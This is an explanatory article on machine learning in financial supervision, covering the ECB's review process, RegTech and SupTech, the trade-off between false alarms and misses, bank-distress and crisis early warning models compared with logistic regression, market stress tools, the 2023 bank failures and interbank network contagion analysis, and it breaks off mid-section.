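# AI-enabled regulatory technology for financial supervision: capabilities, limits and oversight

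## What is AI-enabled regulatory technology?

AI-enabled regulatory technology is software that uses machine learning and related methods to check whether financial firms follow the rules and to give early warning of problems. Banks, insurers, brokers and other supervised firms use it to meet their obligations, for example by screening payments for signs of money laundering. Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee those firms, use it to review the information firms send them and to decide where to look more closely.

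### What supervisors do

A depositor cannot easily find out whether a bank is sound. Checking would cost more than most deposits are worth, and every depositor has a reason to leave the job to somebody else. *Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, describes supervision as an answer to this problem, in which customers in effect delegate monitoring to an authority that has the expertise and can spread the cost. Regulation sets the rules, and supervisors make sure that firms follow them and step in when they do not.

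Financial supervision has four parts. Prudential supervisors check whether a firm has enough capital to absorb losses and enough cash to pay what falls due. Conduct supervisors look at how firms treat customers and behave in markets, including problems such as mis-selling and the manipulation of share prices. Anti-money-laundering supervisors check whether firms know who their customers are and report suspicious dealings. The fourth part is monitoring the financial system as a whole, because banks that look healthy individually may have lent to each other or may all have bet on the same house prices.

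Different authorities often hold these tasks. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the soundness of the largest banks, while other authorities oversee market conduct and money laundering controls. These responsibilities overlap, since weak defences against money laundering also affect a bank's soundness. The ECB joined the meetings of 66 groups of anti-money-laundering supervisors as an observer, according to its annual report on supervision for 2025.

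### From a bank's report to a decision

For example, a bank's profit figure for 2024 goes through the ECB's regular assessment of large banks, the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process. The ECB's *Supervisory methodology 2025* (2025) describes the steps.

The bank's accounting systems produce the figure, and the bank sends it to its supervisors in a standard financial report. Errors can already occur at this stage. The ECB attributes persistent errors in reported data mainly to banks misreading the requirements, problems with internal systems or outside software, and human mistakes. Since June 2025, it has collected banks' explanations for any significant revision of their reports.

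The ECB then places the bank in a group of peers, and a computer compares the bank's profitability indicators with thresholds to produce a score between 1 (low risk) and 4 (high risk). This is conventional automation. Supervisors choose the indicators and thresholds, and regularly test them against what happened afterwards.

A team of supervisors from the ECB and the national authorities then examines what the score leaves out. For example, a large profit may have come from the sale of a building. The team asks whether the bank can earn acceptable returns over the next twelve months and over a whole economic cycle, and considers the bank's strategic position, ability to carry out its plans and resilience to shocks. It may then raise or lower the automated score, but only within a fixed range, and it must document the reasons. The ECB calls this "constrained judgement".

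The team combines this result with its assessments of the bank's governance, risks to capital and risks to liquidity to reach an overall score. It then presents its conclusions to the bank's management. The bank has a right to be heard before any formal decision, which must include reasons. The decision can require more capital, restrict dividends or order the bank to reduce its risks. The 2025 round relied mainly on figures for the end of 2024 and led to decisions for 2026, so our profit figure took effect a year or more after the bank earned the money.

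Oprica and Bobeică (2026), in the ECB working paper *The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements*, found a common element in supervisors' judgements, which could reflect shared worries about the economy or the financial system. They concluded that judgement is critical in adapting the supervisory framework to new risks.

Models can be used at several points along the path. Before the bank sends the report, software can search it for entries that do not match the bank's other records. When the report arrives, anomaly detection, which looks for records that differ from the usual pattern, can flag a profit figure far from the bank's past figures or those of its peers, so that someone can query it before it affects a score. An early warning model can combine the figure with many others to estimate the bank's chance of distress within a set period. During the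 team's review, a language model can search and summarise related documents.

ECB supervisors already use Athena, a platform with language models, to analyse and summarise text, and Navi, a network analysis platform, to study how trouble might spread between institutions. The ECB says both tools free supervisors for decisions that need judgement. But a tool can influence a decision without making it, because a supervisor who sees an alarming estimate first may well read the rest of the file differently.

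### RegTech and SupTech

Both names date from the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments greatly expanded financial regulation. *RegTech in public and private sectors* (Grassi and Lanfranchi, 2022), a review of 74 publications, reports that banks in Europe were spending on average 2% to 4% of their operating costs on compliance with EU rules, and that fines on US banks after the crisis passed $200 billion. On the supervisory side, a deputy governor of the Bank of England said its staff received a billion lines of data a month and worked from a rulebook longer than *War and Peace*.

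The term "RegTech" seems to have no exact date of origin, but it was in use by October 2015, when the Institute of International Finance (IIF), an association of financial firms, wrote of "so-called 'regtech'" in a paper on software for regulatory and compliance problems. IIF (2015) was referring to tools for audit, finance and risk management. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's *Call for Input*, which asked how the regulator could support such technology, quotes a government budget that also uses "so-called". Later writers repeat a definition from the IIF's 2016 report. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025) paraphrases it as the application of technology to make regulatory compliance more effective and efficient.

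The origin of "SupTech" is easier to date. On 14 November 2017 Ravi Menon, the head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, told a conference that regulators needed financial technology as much as the industry did. In *Singapore FinTech journey 2.0*, Menon (2017) named two aims, which were to make supervision more effective and to make its burden on firms less painful. The authority already had a system that studied trading patterns to find accounts acting together to manipulate share prices, or trading in circles to fake interest in a share. It was building another to go through the 3,000 reports of suspicious transactions that firms filed each month. It also planned to make all its data requests machine-readable, so that figures would go from a firm's database to a supervisor's screen without manual copying. Menon added that firms could "gently turn us down" if the authority asked for the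 same data twice.

In July 2018, Broeders and Prenio's *Innovative technology in financial supervision (suptech)* defined SupTech as the use of innovative technology by supervisory agencies to support supervision, a definition now in wide use. Prenio (2024), in *Peering through the hype*, specifies that "innovative" means big data, artificial intelligence or machine learning, and notes that supervisors have always used some generation of technology. By this definition, Athena counts as SupTech, while the ECB's threshold score is an older tool. According to Gambacorta and colleagues, 171 authorities in 107 countries reported SupTech in live use by 2024.

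The terms RegTech and SupTech still overlap because RegTech came first and at times covered the tools of both firms and authorities. *FinTech, RegTech, and the Reconceptualization of Financial Regulation* (Arner, Barberis and Buckley, 2017) defines RegTech as the use of technology in regulatory monitoring, reporting and compliance, which includes both the authority that monitors and the firm that complies. Grassi and Lanfranchi also use RegTech for both, but they recount that the term stayed attached to firms' tools when authorities' tools got their own name. In *The Use of Supervisory and Regulatory Technology by Authorities and Regulated Institutions* (2020), the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial authorities, uses RegTech for the tools of regulated institutions and SupTech for those of authorities.

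The same technology can be both RegTech and SupTech. Menon's machine-readable form is RegTech when a firm uses it and SupTech when a supervisor does. The form is not AI, and both terms cover a lot of other useful infrastructure that is not AI either. The division by user is still worth keeping, because a bank and a public authority answer to different people when a tool goes wrong.

### The kinds of model

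In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, such as "flag any bank whose capital ratio is below 10%". In machine learning, the computer derives the rules from data, and there are two main ways to do this.

Supervised learning trains a program on data labelled with the correct answers. (The word "supervised" refers to these labels, not to financial supervisors.) For example, an analyst collects past records of several thousand banks and labels each bank as failed or survived. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The analyst then applies the resulting rule to banks whose outcomes are not yet known. The method needs many labelled examples, but bank failures are rare.

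Unsupervised learning uses data without labels. The program groups similar records or measures how much each record differs from the rest. Most anomaly detection works this way. An unusual record may reflect fraud, a typing error or an honest business unlike any other, so a person has to check it.

Deep learning can work with or without labels. It uses neural networks, which are simple calculations stacked in many layers, each working on the results of the one before. Given enough data, these networks can pick up patterns in text or in long sequences of payments that simpler methods miss. However, the rule a network learns is spread across millions or billions of numbers, so nobody can tell just by reading them why a bank received a particular score.

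Language models are deep-learning systems trained on very large amounts of text, initially to predict the next word or part of a word. A supervisor can use one to summarise an inspection report, compare a bank's lending policy with a regulation or draft a letter. The output usually reads well even when it is wrong, so supervisors still need to check it against the source.

Network analysis represents data as nodes, such as banks, companies or accounts, and the links between them, such as loans or payments. Suppose bank A has lent heavily to bank B, and B to bank C. If C fails, B's losses could leave it unable to repay A, but a table with one row per bank can make A look safe. Analysts can trace such losses along the links without machine learning, or they can use measurements of the network as inputs to another kind of model.

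### False alarms and misses

Any tool that flags banks, payments or trades can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a flag where nothing is wrong. A miss is a real problem without a flag. Two ratios summarise how often each happens:

- Precision is the share of flags that are right.
- Recall is the share of real problems that the tool flags.

A hypothetical example shows why a supervisor needs both. Suppose 20 of 4,000 banks will fail within a year. A model flags 18 of them, but it also flags 199 (5%) of the 3,980 sound banks.

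| | Will fail | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 199 | 217 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 3,781 | 3,783 |
| Total | 20 | 3,980 | 4,000 |

The model flags 18 of the 20 banks that fail, a recall of 90%, and clears 95% of sound banks. But only 18 of its 217 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%, so more than nine in ten are false alarms.

Sound banks outnumber failing ones by almost 200 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct warnings. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to rare events for the same reason. This model classifies 95% of banks correctly, but a model that never flagged any bank would be correct for about 99.5% of them while missing every failure.

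Precision also depends on how many banks fail. Suppose that in a crisis 200 of the 4,000 banks are going to fail, and the model still catches 90% of failures and flags 5% of sound banks. It now produces 180 correct flags and 190 false alarms, so precision rises to 49% even though the model has not improved. A precision figure from a crisis sample is therefore a poor guide to the share of flags that will be right in a quiet year.

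Flags help a supervisor with limited staff decide which banks to review. A flagged bank has about one chance in twelve of failing, against one in 200 for banks in general. If the staff can manage 50 thorough reviews a year and pick from the 217 flagged banks at random, they can expect to find about four of the 20 banks that will fail. Picking at random from all 4,000 banks would find only about one every four years. But reviewing 50 flagged banks still leaves some 14 correctly flagged banks unexamined. Ranking the flags by estimated risk would help, as would a quick desk check to weed out the obvious false alarms.

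Each of those checks takes time away from other work. Prenio notes that authorities short of resources are already prone to delays in assessing problems, escalating them and deciding what to do. Checking payments also takes up time in banks' compliance departments. El Harras and Salahddine call reducing false positives (false alarms) a key challenge in transaction monitoring, where human analysts must examine the alerts.

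The supervisor can reduce the number of flags by raising the estimated risk at which the model flags a bank. If only 1% of sound banks now trigger a flag, about 40, and the model catches 12 of the 20 failures, precision rises to 23% and the 52 flags nearly fit the year's 50 reviews. But the number of missed failures rises from two to eight. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wasted review and a late discovery each do, which no property of the model can settle. Under the first setting, staff would carry out about twelve reviews for each failing bank they found, which is worth the effort if early action prevents a costly collapse but not if they could have done little anyway.

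Misses are harder to manage because they don't prompt a review. Under the first setting, the two missed banks are among 3,783 unflagged ones, and a supervisor who spends the whole year on flagged banks will not find them. Finding them requires reviewing some unflagged banks too. Supervisors eventually learn of a missed bank failure, but a missed case of money laundering may never come to light, and then nobody can calculate the true recall.

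## Can machine learning warn that a bank or a market is heading for trouble?

In tests, early warning models flag most of the banks that later run into difficulty, but they usually also flag many that do not. Economists at central banks have argued for years over whether machine learning does this better than logistic regression, an older and simpler method. Much of the argument is about how they built and tested their models.

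### Deciding what to predict

A model needs past examples of trouble to learn from, and large European banks hardly ever fail. Malikkidou and Strohbach (2025), in *Predicting bank distress in Europe*, got round this by predicting weakness instead of failure. They worked with data from the European Banking Authority, an EU agency that coordinates bank supervision, and counted a bank as distressed if it met any of these conditions:

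- Its best-quality capital, as a share of its risk-weighted assets, was no more than 0.5 percentage points above the level supervisors expected.
- Its capital was no more than one percentage point above the minimum of 3% of total assets, with no allowance for how risky those assets were.
- Its liquid assets were no more than 25 percentage points above the minimum, which is 100% of the cash it could lose in a 30-day crisis.

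The data cover 176 banks from 2017 to September 2023, and 455 of the 3,298 quarterly observations (14%) count as distress under this definition. Each cut-off captures roughly the weakest 5% of observations, so "distress" means weak by the standards of those years, when European banks were mostly profitable and well capitalised.

Suss and Treitel (2019), in *Predicting bank distress in the UK with machine learning*, used the confidential risk scores that British supervisors gave to 170 banks between 2006 and 2012. They counted a bank as in distress if its score was in the "high" range. This definition includes banks whose problems supervisors fixed before the public heard of them. But a model trained on supervisors' opinions learns to predict those opinions, including the mistaken ones. The scores came from the Financial Services Authority, which the government abolished after the financial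 crisis, and Suss and Treitel ask whether the regulator assigned them competently.

The analyst must also choose how far ahead the model should predict. Malikkidou and Strohbach gave their model only information one to two years old, so that a warning would leave supervisors at least a year to act. Warnings closer to the event are usually more accurate but less useful.

Malikkidou and Strohbach started with 7,058 candidate indicators, including measures of banks' profits, capital, funding and bad loans, national figures such as unemployment, and changes in all of these over time. They discarded indicators that had too many missing values, barely varied or duplicated others, which left 33. They also dropped every observation missing any of the 33, cutting the number of banks from 176 to 108. A model built this way gives no estimate for a bank with gaps in its reports, although the gaps may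 themselves be a sign of trouble.

### Fitting the model

Logistic regression gives each indicator a weight, adds up the weighted indicators and converts the total into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

The Xs are the indicators, the βs are their weights and α is a constant. The computer finds the weights that make the recorded outcomes most likely.

Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, fitted an early warning model to data from 15 advanced economies to estimate the chance that a banking crisis would begin within the next 5 to 12 quarters. When all ten indicators are at their average levels, the estimated probability is about 6%. If credit relative to the size of the economy is two standard deviations above its average, an unusually high level, the probability rises to 15%. If house prices,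 investment and the country's foreign deficit are also two standard deviations above their averages, it reaches about 80%.

Anyone can check this arithmetic and see which indicator made the difference. But unless the analyst writes in exceptions, each indicator adds to the total at the same rate, regardless of its own level or the levels of the others. The economy may not work this way. Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, found that sustained credit growth was typically harmless below about 3% a year, but that the risk of a crisis rose steeply once growth went well beyond that.

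Decision trees can detect such patterns on their own. A tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether credit growth exceeds 3%, and each question can depend on the previous answer. A single large tree tends to fit the quirks of its data. To reduce this problem, a random forest combines hundreds of trees, each built from a random part of the data, with its questions chosen from random subsets of the indicators. The forest's estimate is the share of trees that predict distress. Boosted trees are built one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A recurrent neural network processes observations in time order and updates a running summary at each step, which makes it suitable for daily market data.

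Because distress is rare, any of these models may flag too few cases. Malikkidou and Strohbach's random forest at first caught only 40% of distressed observations. After they randomly removed sound banks from the training data to balance the two groups, it caught 88%, but it also flagged 20% of sound observations, up from 3%. Removing sound banks also makes the model's probabilities too high, because distress is much more common in the training data than in reality. Supervisors can still use the probabilities to rank banks, but should not read an output of 60% as a 60% chance of distress.

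### Setting the alarm

To turn probabilities into warnings, the supervisor needs a threshold above which the model raises a flag. One common method is to choose the threshold with the lowest loss, L, on past data:

L = θ × miss rate + (1 − θ) × false-alarm rate

Here the miss rate is the share of troubled banks that the model fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound banks that it flags. θ (theta) is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the supervisor puts on misses.

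Suppose model A misses 20% of troubled banks and flags 30% of sound ones, while model B misses 40% and flags 10%. At θ = 0.5, both have a loss of 0.25, so neither is better. At θ = 0.8, model A's loss is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.22 and model B's is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34, so A is better.

However, a supervisor with these priorities would do slightly better by flagging every bank than by using A. Flagging every bank produces no misses and a false-alarm rate of 100%, which gives a loss of 0.20 at θ = 0.8. Beutel and colleagues therefore report "relative usefulness", which compares a model's loss with that of the better of two simple rules, flagging every bank and flagging none. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does only as well as the better rule scores 0. Model A scores 0.5 when θ is 0.5, but −0.1 when θ is 0.8.

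The formula also doesn't account for how rare trouble is, because it measures missed failures as a share of failing banks and false alarms as a share of sound ones. If one bank in 200 fails, missing that bank at θ = 0.5 counts as much as flagging all 199 sound ones. So a weight that looks neutral treats a missed failure as about 200 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be right for a large bank, but the supervisor ought to choose that ratio knowingly.

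Malikkidou and Strohbach put 75% of the weight on missing a bank in trouble. They argue that a false alarm does limited harm because it only leads to a closer look at the bank. That is true only if the authority has enough staff to take that look.

### Testing on data the model has not seen

A flexible model can fit past data almost perfectly and still be useless for prediction. In Beutel and colleagues' study, a random forest with all ten indicators had a usefulness of 0.99 on the data it was trained on, but −0.003 on later data. The usefulness of logistic regression rose from 0.51 to 0.61. The forest had overfitted, meaning it had learned chance patterns in the sample along with any that would hold in future.

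A near-perfect fit is a reason for suspicion. Beutel and colleagues describe a world where half of all cases have an 80% chance of ending in a crisis and the other half a 20% chance. Even someone who knew these chances exactly would miss 20% of crises and raise false alarms in 20% of the other cases, for a usefulness score of only 0.6. A model that scored 0.99 on such data would have fitted a good deal of random variation.

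To imitate real use, Beutel and colleagues re-estimated each model every quarter from the third quarter of 2005, using only what an analyst could have known at the time. A forecast made at the start of 2006 generally had to rely on data up to the start of 2003, because nobody could yet tell whether the quarters since then were the run-up to a crisis.

Many other studies use cross-validation. The analyst randomly divides the data into, for example, five parts, trains the model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test. This makes good use of scarce data, but it allows a model trained on data from 2008 to be used to predict events in 1991. It can also leak information about the test cases into the training data. If a bank's figures for March and September are in the training data and those for June are in the test data, a model can do well by recognising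 the bank. Suss and Treitel prevented this by testing only on banks and quarters that were both absent from the training data. Malikkidou and Strohbach's first test used a random split, so this kind of leak may have inflated its results, but they added a second test on later data.

### Does machine learning beat simple regression?

Beutel and colleagues compared regression with four machine learning methods, using data on 22 banking crises between 1970 and 2016. With all the indicators included, regression performed much better on later data than any of the machine learning methods. It still performed better when they changed the weight on misses, removed the 1970s, transformed the indicators differently or used another list of crises, though a machine learning method did better with some smaller sets of indicators. Several papers had reported by 2018 that random forests and similar methods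 outperformed regression in predicting crises. Beutel and colleagues suggested that these papers had relied on cross-validation or had trained their models on very few crises. The published version of their study, *Does Machine Learning Help us Predict Banking Crises?*, came to the same conclusion.

Bluwstein and colleagues, who first issued their paper at the Bank of England in 2020, used older data to include more crises. Their yearly data covered 17 countries from 1870 to 2016 and, after exclusions, contained the build-up to 49 crises. Extremely randomised trees, a variant of the random forest, performed best in cross-validation. With the threshold set so that each model caught 80% of pre-crisis years, this method raised false alarms in 18% of ordinary years, compared with 31% for regression, or about 150 fewer false alarms in their sample. The tree method entirely missed six of the 49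 crises.

They also ran a stricter test, in which the models forecast each year from 1946 to 2016 using only earlier data. They measured the results by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen pre-crisis year a higher risk than a randomly chosen ordinary year. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A neural network scored 0.833, extremely randomised trees 0.813 and regression 0.789, but none of the differences was statistically significant. From 2004 onwards, nearly the same period as Beutel and colleagues' test, regression scored 0.867 and the ordinary random forest 0.846. Machine learning clearly outperformed regression in cross-validation, but its smaller lead in forecasting could be due to chance, so the two papers disagree less than their abstracts suggest.

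Bluwstein and colleagues preferred cross-validation because there are so few crises that a forecasting test can hardly separate good models from mediocre ones, and because their data contained too few years after 2008 to test a model that had learned from that crisis. This is a fair point, but it means the evidence is weak, and a supervisor still has to forecast. Gelos, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, has suggested another explanation, that the more favourable papers define financial crises more widely. That may contribute, but Bluwstein and colleagues' definition is also about banks: runs, heavy losses, and bankruptcies or rescues.

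Individual banks provide many more examples than countries do. In Suss and Treitel's study, the random forest missed 16.7% of distressed cases and regression missed 20.0%, at about the same false-alarm rate. The forest also performed best when they trained the models on eight quarters and tested them on the next four, although every model did worse and the forest's lead over boosted trees was no longer significant. However, 57% of their observations counted as distressed, because the data covered the financial crisis and its aftermath. If only 5% of banks were at high risk, about one flag in nine would be correct at the same error rates.

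The random forest's advantage over regression also depends on the threshold. When Suss and Treitel lowered it to catch more cases, the forest missed 2.2% of them but flagged 73% of sound banks, while regression missed 6.7% and flagged 56%. At θ = 0.8, both models have a loss of about 0.16.

The data in these studies end in 2012 or 2016. Malikkidou and Strohbach tested a random forest and a regression on later data, from mid-2022 to September 2023. The forest caught 86% of distressed observations and the regression caught 71%, and the forest also raised fewer false alarms. On a loss measure that puts 75% of the weight on misses, the forest scored 0.135. The regression scored 0.253, marginally worse than the 0.25 from flagging every bank.

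| Study and test | Measure | Logistic regression | Forest of trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beutel and colleagues, later data | Relative usefulness | 0.605 | −0.003 |
| Bluwstein and colleagues, cross-validation | False alarms when catching 80% | 31% | 18% |
| Bluwstein and colleagues, later data | AUC | 0.789 | 0.813 |
| Suss and Treitel, cross-validation | Misses; false alarms | 20.0%; 33.2% | 16.7%; 33.6% |
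| Malikkidou and Strohbach, later data | Misses; false alarms | 28.6%; 15.6% | 14.3%; 11.1% |

The most recent result is the most favorable to machine learning, but it is based on very few cases of distress. The published percentages imply that the test had 430 observations, of which 14 were in distress. The forest found 12 of them and regression found 10. Each observation is one bank in one quarter, so the 14 may come from even fewer banks. The difference in false alarms is larger, with 46 for the forest and 65 for regression.

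On the same figures, supervisors would have had to deal with 58 flags from the forest, and about one in five was correct. In the earlier test on a random split, nearly half of the forest's flags were correct, mainly because distress was about five times as common in that sample.

A random forest seems likely to do somewhat better than regression at predicting distress in individual banks, where there are hundreds of past examples. It seems unlikely to have a dependable advantage for national crises, where there are a few dozen examples at most. An authority can also run both models. Suss and Treitel got their best results by combining the estimates of six models, though the improvement over the forest alone was small.

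The choice of indicators may matter more than the choice of model. Bluwstein and colleagues added three indicators to a regression: credit growth abroad, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates at home, and the same gap abroad. This raised the regression's AUC on the data used to fit it from 0.76 to 0.85. In cross-validation, switching from regression to their best machine learning method raised the AUC by about half as much.

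*Failing Banks* (2024), by Correia, Luck and Verner, studied more than 150 years of bank failures in the United States. It found that banks typically have rising losses, shrinking capital and a growing dependence on expensive funding before they fail. Simple ratios from published accounts were enough to make failures highly predictable. Malikkidou and Strohbach's random forest likewise drew most on measures of profitability and capital, including what banks paid for deposits. A short list of well-chosen ratios therefore gives a supervisor much of what a more elaborate model can offer.

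Another advantage of regression is that people can follow it. Several of these studies try to make machine learning predictions easier to follow with Shapley values, a technique from game theory. An indicator's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much the prediction changes when that indicator is added to each possible combination of the others. This divides a prediction into a contribution from each indicator. For example, Bluwstein and colleagues found that global credit growth dominated the warning for the United States before 2008, while in Spain domestic credit was also important. But Shapley values only describe what the model relied on. A supervisor can't use them to work out how far the risk would fall if the bank raised more capital, and Suss and Treitel note that such questions are much easier to handle with a linear model.

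### Forecasting stress in markets

Markets produce new data every day, so a model has far more to learn from than it would with banks' quarterly reports. But markets can also stop working normally within days, which makes it harder to give an early warning.

In a BIS working paper, *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets*, Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues (2025) combined a recurrent neural network with a language model. They measured stress by the gap between the direct exchange rate of two currencies and the rate obtained by going through a third. Suppose a euro costs 1.10 dollars and a dollar costs 150 yen. Changing euros into dollars and then into yen gives 165 yen per euro, so the direct price should also be 165. If it is 166, traders can make a riskless profit, and their trades close the gap. According to the paper, this takes seconds in normal times, and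 large or lasting gaps are a sign that something is preventing traders from doing their usual business.

The network learned from more than 100 daily market indicators to forecast the average size of these gaps. Each day it also gives every indicator a weight that shows how much it counts in the forecast. The language model then searches financial news for stories related to the indicators with the largest weights, so an analyst can read about what might lie behind the forecast.

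Aquilina and colleagues report that the tool identified raised risks three months before the banking turmoil of March 2023, and again before the stress in the US government debt market that October, in both cases on data it had not been trained on. This is encouraging, but two successes are too few to show how often the tool raises false alarms. Iason (2025), a consultancy that summarised the paper, notes that the network was not consistently more accurate than autoregressive models, which forecast a series from its own recent values. The network's forecasts were smoother, which may make a gradual build-up of risk easier to notice.

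The news search is harder to test. In a case study, the language model searched news from July 2023 for early signs of October's trouble. If its training data included text from after October, it could have picked out the relevant stories in hindsight, so a fair test requires a model trained before the event. The news it finds is only a lead. The weights show which indicators the forecast depended on, but neither the weights nor a matching news story can establish what is causing the stress.

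Gelos's presentation also describes a BIS tool that Aldasoro, Hördahl, Schrimpf and Zhu published in March 2025. It uses decision trees to forecast a range of possible market conditions and how likely each is. This is useful because supervisors mostly care about severe cases, and the average forecast can look the same on two days when the chance of severe stress is 2% on one and 15% on the other. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) calls both BIS tools promising but says that predicting market stress "remains an elusive task".

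ECB researchers distinguish between vulnerabilities in the financial system and the events that trigger a crisis, the *Cyprus Mail* reported in *AI could strengthen financial stability monitoring* (2026). For example, a country can carry heavy mortgage debt for years before a jump in interest rates triggers a crisis. Models like those of Beutel and colleagues mostly measure vulnerabilities, which is partly why their timing is so imprecise. The researchers' new indicator, SPOT, uses AI to analyse millions of news reports and estimate how likely and how severe potential triggers are. It should complement the older models, though it can detect only dangers that journalists are already writing about.

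A supervisor who receives a market-wide warning still has to find the weak banks. A signal in the euro–yen market three months before March 2023 would not have pointed to a bank in California.

### What would a warning have been worth in 2023?

In the turmoil that began in March 2023, authorities closed, took over or rescued three American regional banks (Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic) and Credit Suisse, one of the world's most important banks. *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (BIS, 2026) summarises what an international committee of bank supervisors learned from it. Supervisors had identified problems at these banks and raised them with management, but did not act early or forcefully enough to prevent the failures. An accurate model would therefore have given them little new information.

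Pablo Hernández de Cos, the head of the BIS, said in May 2026 that the root causes of bank failures were mostly qualitative, such as poor governance, weak management and unsustainable business models. *Early supervisory intervention is key to heading off bank failures* (Roland, 2026) reports his conclusion that a purely rules-based approach is unlikely to catch such risks in time. A model based on financial ratios has a similar weakness, since bad management may not affect the ratios until late.

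But the problems were only partly "qualitative". The three American banks had a concentrated exposure to interest rates and large, uninsured deposits. An analyst can measure these, though standard ratios did not reflect them. Suppose a bank with capital of 10 holds bonds worth 100, which it plans to keep until they mature. Interest rates rise, and the bonds' market value falls to 85. Under the accounting rules for such bonds, the bank can still report capital of 10. If its depositors leave and it has to sell the bonds, it loses 15 and is insolvent.

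Under Malikkidou and Strohbach's definition, this bank would not count as distressed on capital grounds until it sold the bonds, and a model trained on that definition would learn to treat similar banks as safe. Liquidity ratios can mislead in the same way. Credit Suisse consistently met the standard for stable long-term funding before it failed, because the standard assumed that depositors would withdraw much less than they did. Adding unrealised losses and uninsured deposits to the indicators would help, but a model can learn how dangerous they are only from past cases in which they led to trouble, while a supervisor who understands the mechanism can worry about them without such cases.

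According to the BIS, the failed banks were also outliers among their peers. Anomaly detection might therefore have identified them without training on examples of failure, provided it had the right data.

A warning is most useful when it arrives in time to change what supervisors do. The ECB's annual review can take a year or more to turn a bank's figures into a binding requirement, so if a model correctly predicts trouble within a year, that year could end before the bank has to do anything. Supervisors who want to benefit from such a model need to be ready to act outside the annual cycle, while the bank still meets its formal requirements. The lack of a warning can also do harm, because a supervisor with doubts about a bank's management may find it harder to press them when the model puts the bank at low risk.

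Acting on warnings also makes it harder to judge the model afterwards. If a supervisor responds to a flag by making a bank raise capital, and the bank recovers, the flag will appear in the data as a false alarm. Bluwstein and colleagues suspect that some of their model's false alarms were dangers that governments had averted. A model retrained on such data would rate similar banks as safe. To avoid this, an authority has to record what its staff did after each flag, and when.

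## How does network analysis show where losses would spread?

The models in the previous section assess each bank mostly on its own figures. In network analysis, the analyst assumes that a bank fails or an asset loses value, then traces which other banks lose money as a result. This requires data on who owes what to whom and a rule for how one bank's loss causes losses at others. The data are usually incomplete, and the results depend heavily on the rule.

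### Drawing the map

The nodes are banks and the links are loans, each marked with its amount. (Investigators of money laundering draw similar maps of accounts and payments.)

In the EU, the main source is the large exposure report. A bank must report to its supervisor every borrower, or group of connected borrowers, to which its exposure is at least 10% of its capital. The supervisor matches the names across banks and merges subsidiaries with their parent companies. Covi, Kok and Meller, in *Using large exposure data to gauge the systemic importance*, mapped the euro area's large banks from these reports. They found relatively few links between banks, in a pattern that suggests a core of closely connected banks and a periphery that deals mainly with the core.

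Mapping derivatives requires other data, which firms send to central databases called trade repositories. A firm's exposure is what the other side would owe it if the contract ended today, minus any collateral the other side has handed over. The amount changes with market prices, so a map of derivatives goes out of date much faster than a map of loans.

Banks can also hurt each other without any contract between them. Suppose bank X needs cash and sells so much of a bond that its price falls by 5%. Bank Y holds 100 of the same bond, so it loses 5. Supervisors can find these shared holdings in lists of the securities each bank holds. In *Interconnected banks and systemically important exposures*, Roncoroni, Battiston and colleagues combined loans, securities and shared types of asset for 26 large euro area banks. In *Measuring Capital at Risk in the UK banking sector*, Covi, Brookes and Raja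 (2022) at the Bank of England built a map that covers roughly 90% of the British banking system's assets.

Few maps are this complete. *The Physics of Financial Networks* (2021) points out that authorities typically see only their own jurisdiction, so a British supervisor may know what a British bank has lent to a German one but not who the German bank has then lent the money to. Researchers outside the authorities usually have even less data, because it is confidential.

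### Estimating the missing links

A bank's published accounts may show its total lending to other banks and total borrowing from them, but not which banks these are. The traditional way to estimate the individual loans, called maximum entropy, is to choose the pattern that fits all the totals with as few other assumptions as possible. This spreads each bank's lending over all the others, roughly in proportion to how much they borrow.

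Suppose a bank has lent 30 in total, and three other banks account for 50%, 30% and 20% of borrowing. The method estimates loans of about 15, 9 and 6. But the bank may have lent all 30 to the smallest borrower. If that borrower fails and repays nothing, the bank loses 30 rather than the estimated 6.

*Systemic liquidity contagion in the European interbank market* (2019) notes that maximum entropy, using only these totals, connects every bank to every other, while real networks are sparse. It is hard to predict which way this biases the results. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson, in a Bank of England working paper, found that as networks become more connected, the risk of contagion first rises and then falls, other things being equal.

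Newer methods therefore estimate which links exist before estimating the amounts. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in *DebtRank*, had only the totals for 183 listed European banks. They first drew links at random with a "fitness model", in which the chance of a link depends on characteristics of the two banks, such as size. They then filled in amounts and rescaled them repeatedly until each bank's lending and borrowing matched its accounts. Because the links were drawn at random, they repeated the procedure to get 100 possible networks and reported the average and range of the results.

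Reporting a range is a reasonable response to incomplete data, but the range covers only the networks that the method can produce. A method can also get a network's general shape right without getting individual loans right. *Reconstruction of Interbank Network using Ridge Entropy Maximization Model* (2020) estimated Japan's interbank network from balance sheets for 2000 to 2016. It reproduced the sparse links of the real network, partly by ruling out loans within most categories of bank, and a core and periphery then emerged without being built into the model. This is encouraging for research on the system as a whole, but a supervisor who wants to know who would lose money if a particular bank failed needs data on the actual loans.

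### From default to distress

Under the older rule for spreading losses, a bank passes losses to its lenders only if it defaults, however weak it becomes before then. When it defaults, the lenders write off what it owed them. If a lender's loss is larger than its equity (what it owns minus what it owes), that lender fails too, and its own lenders take losses.

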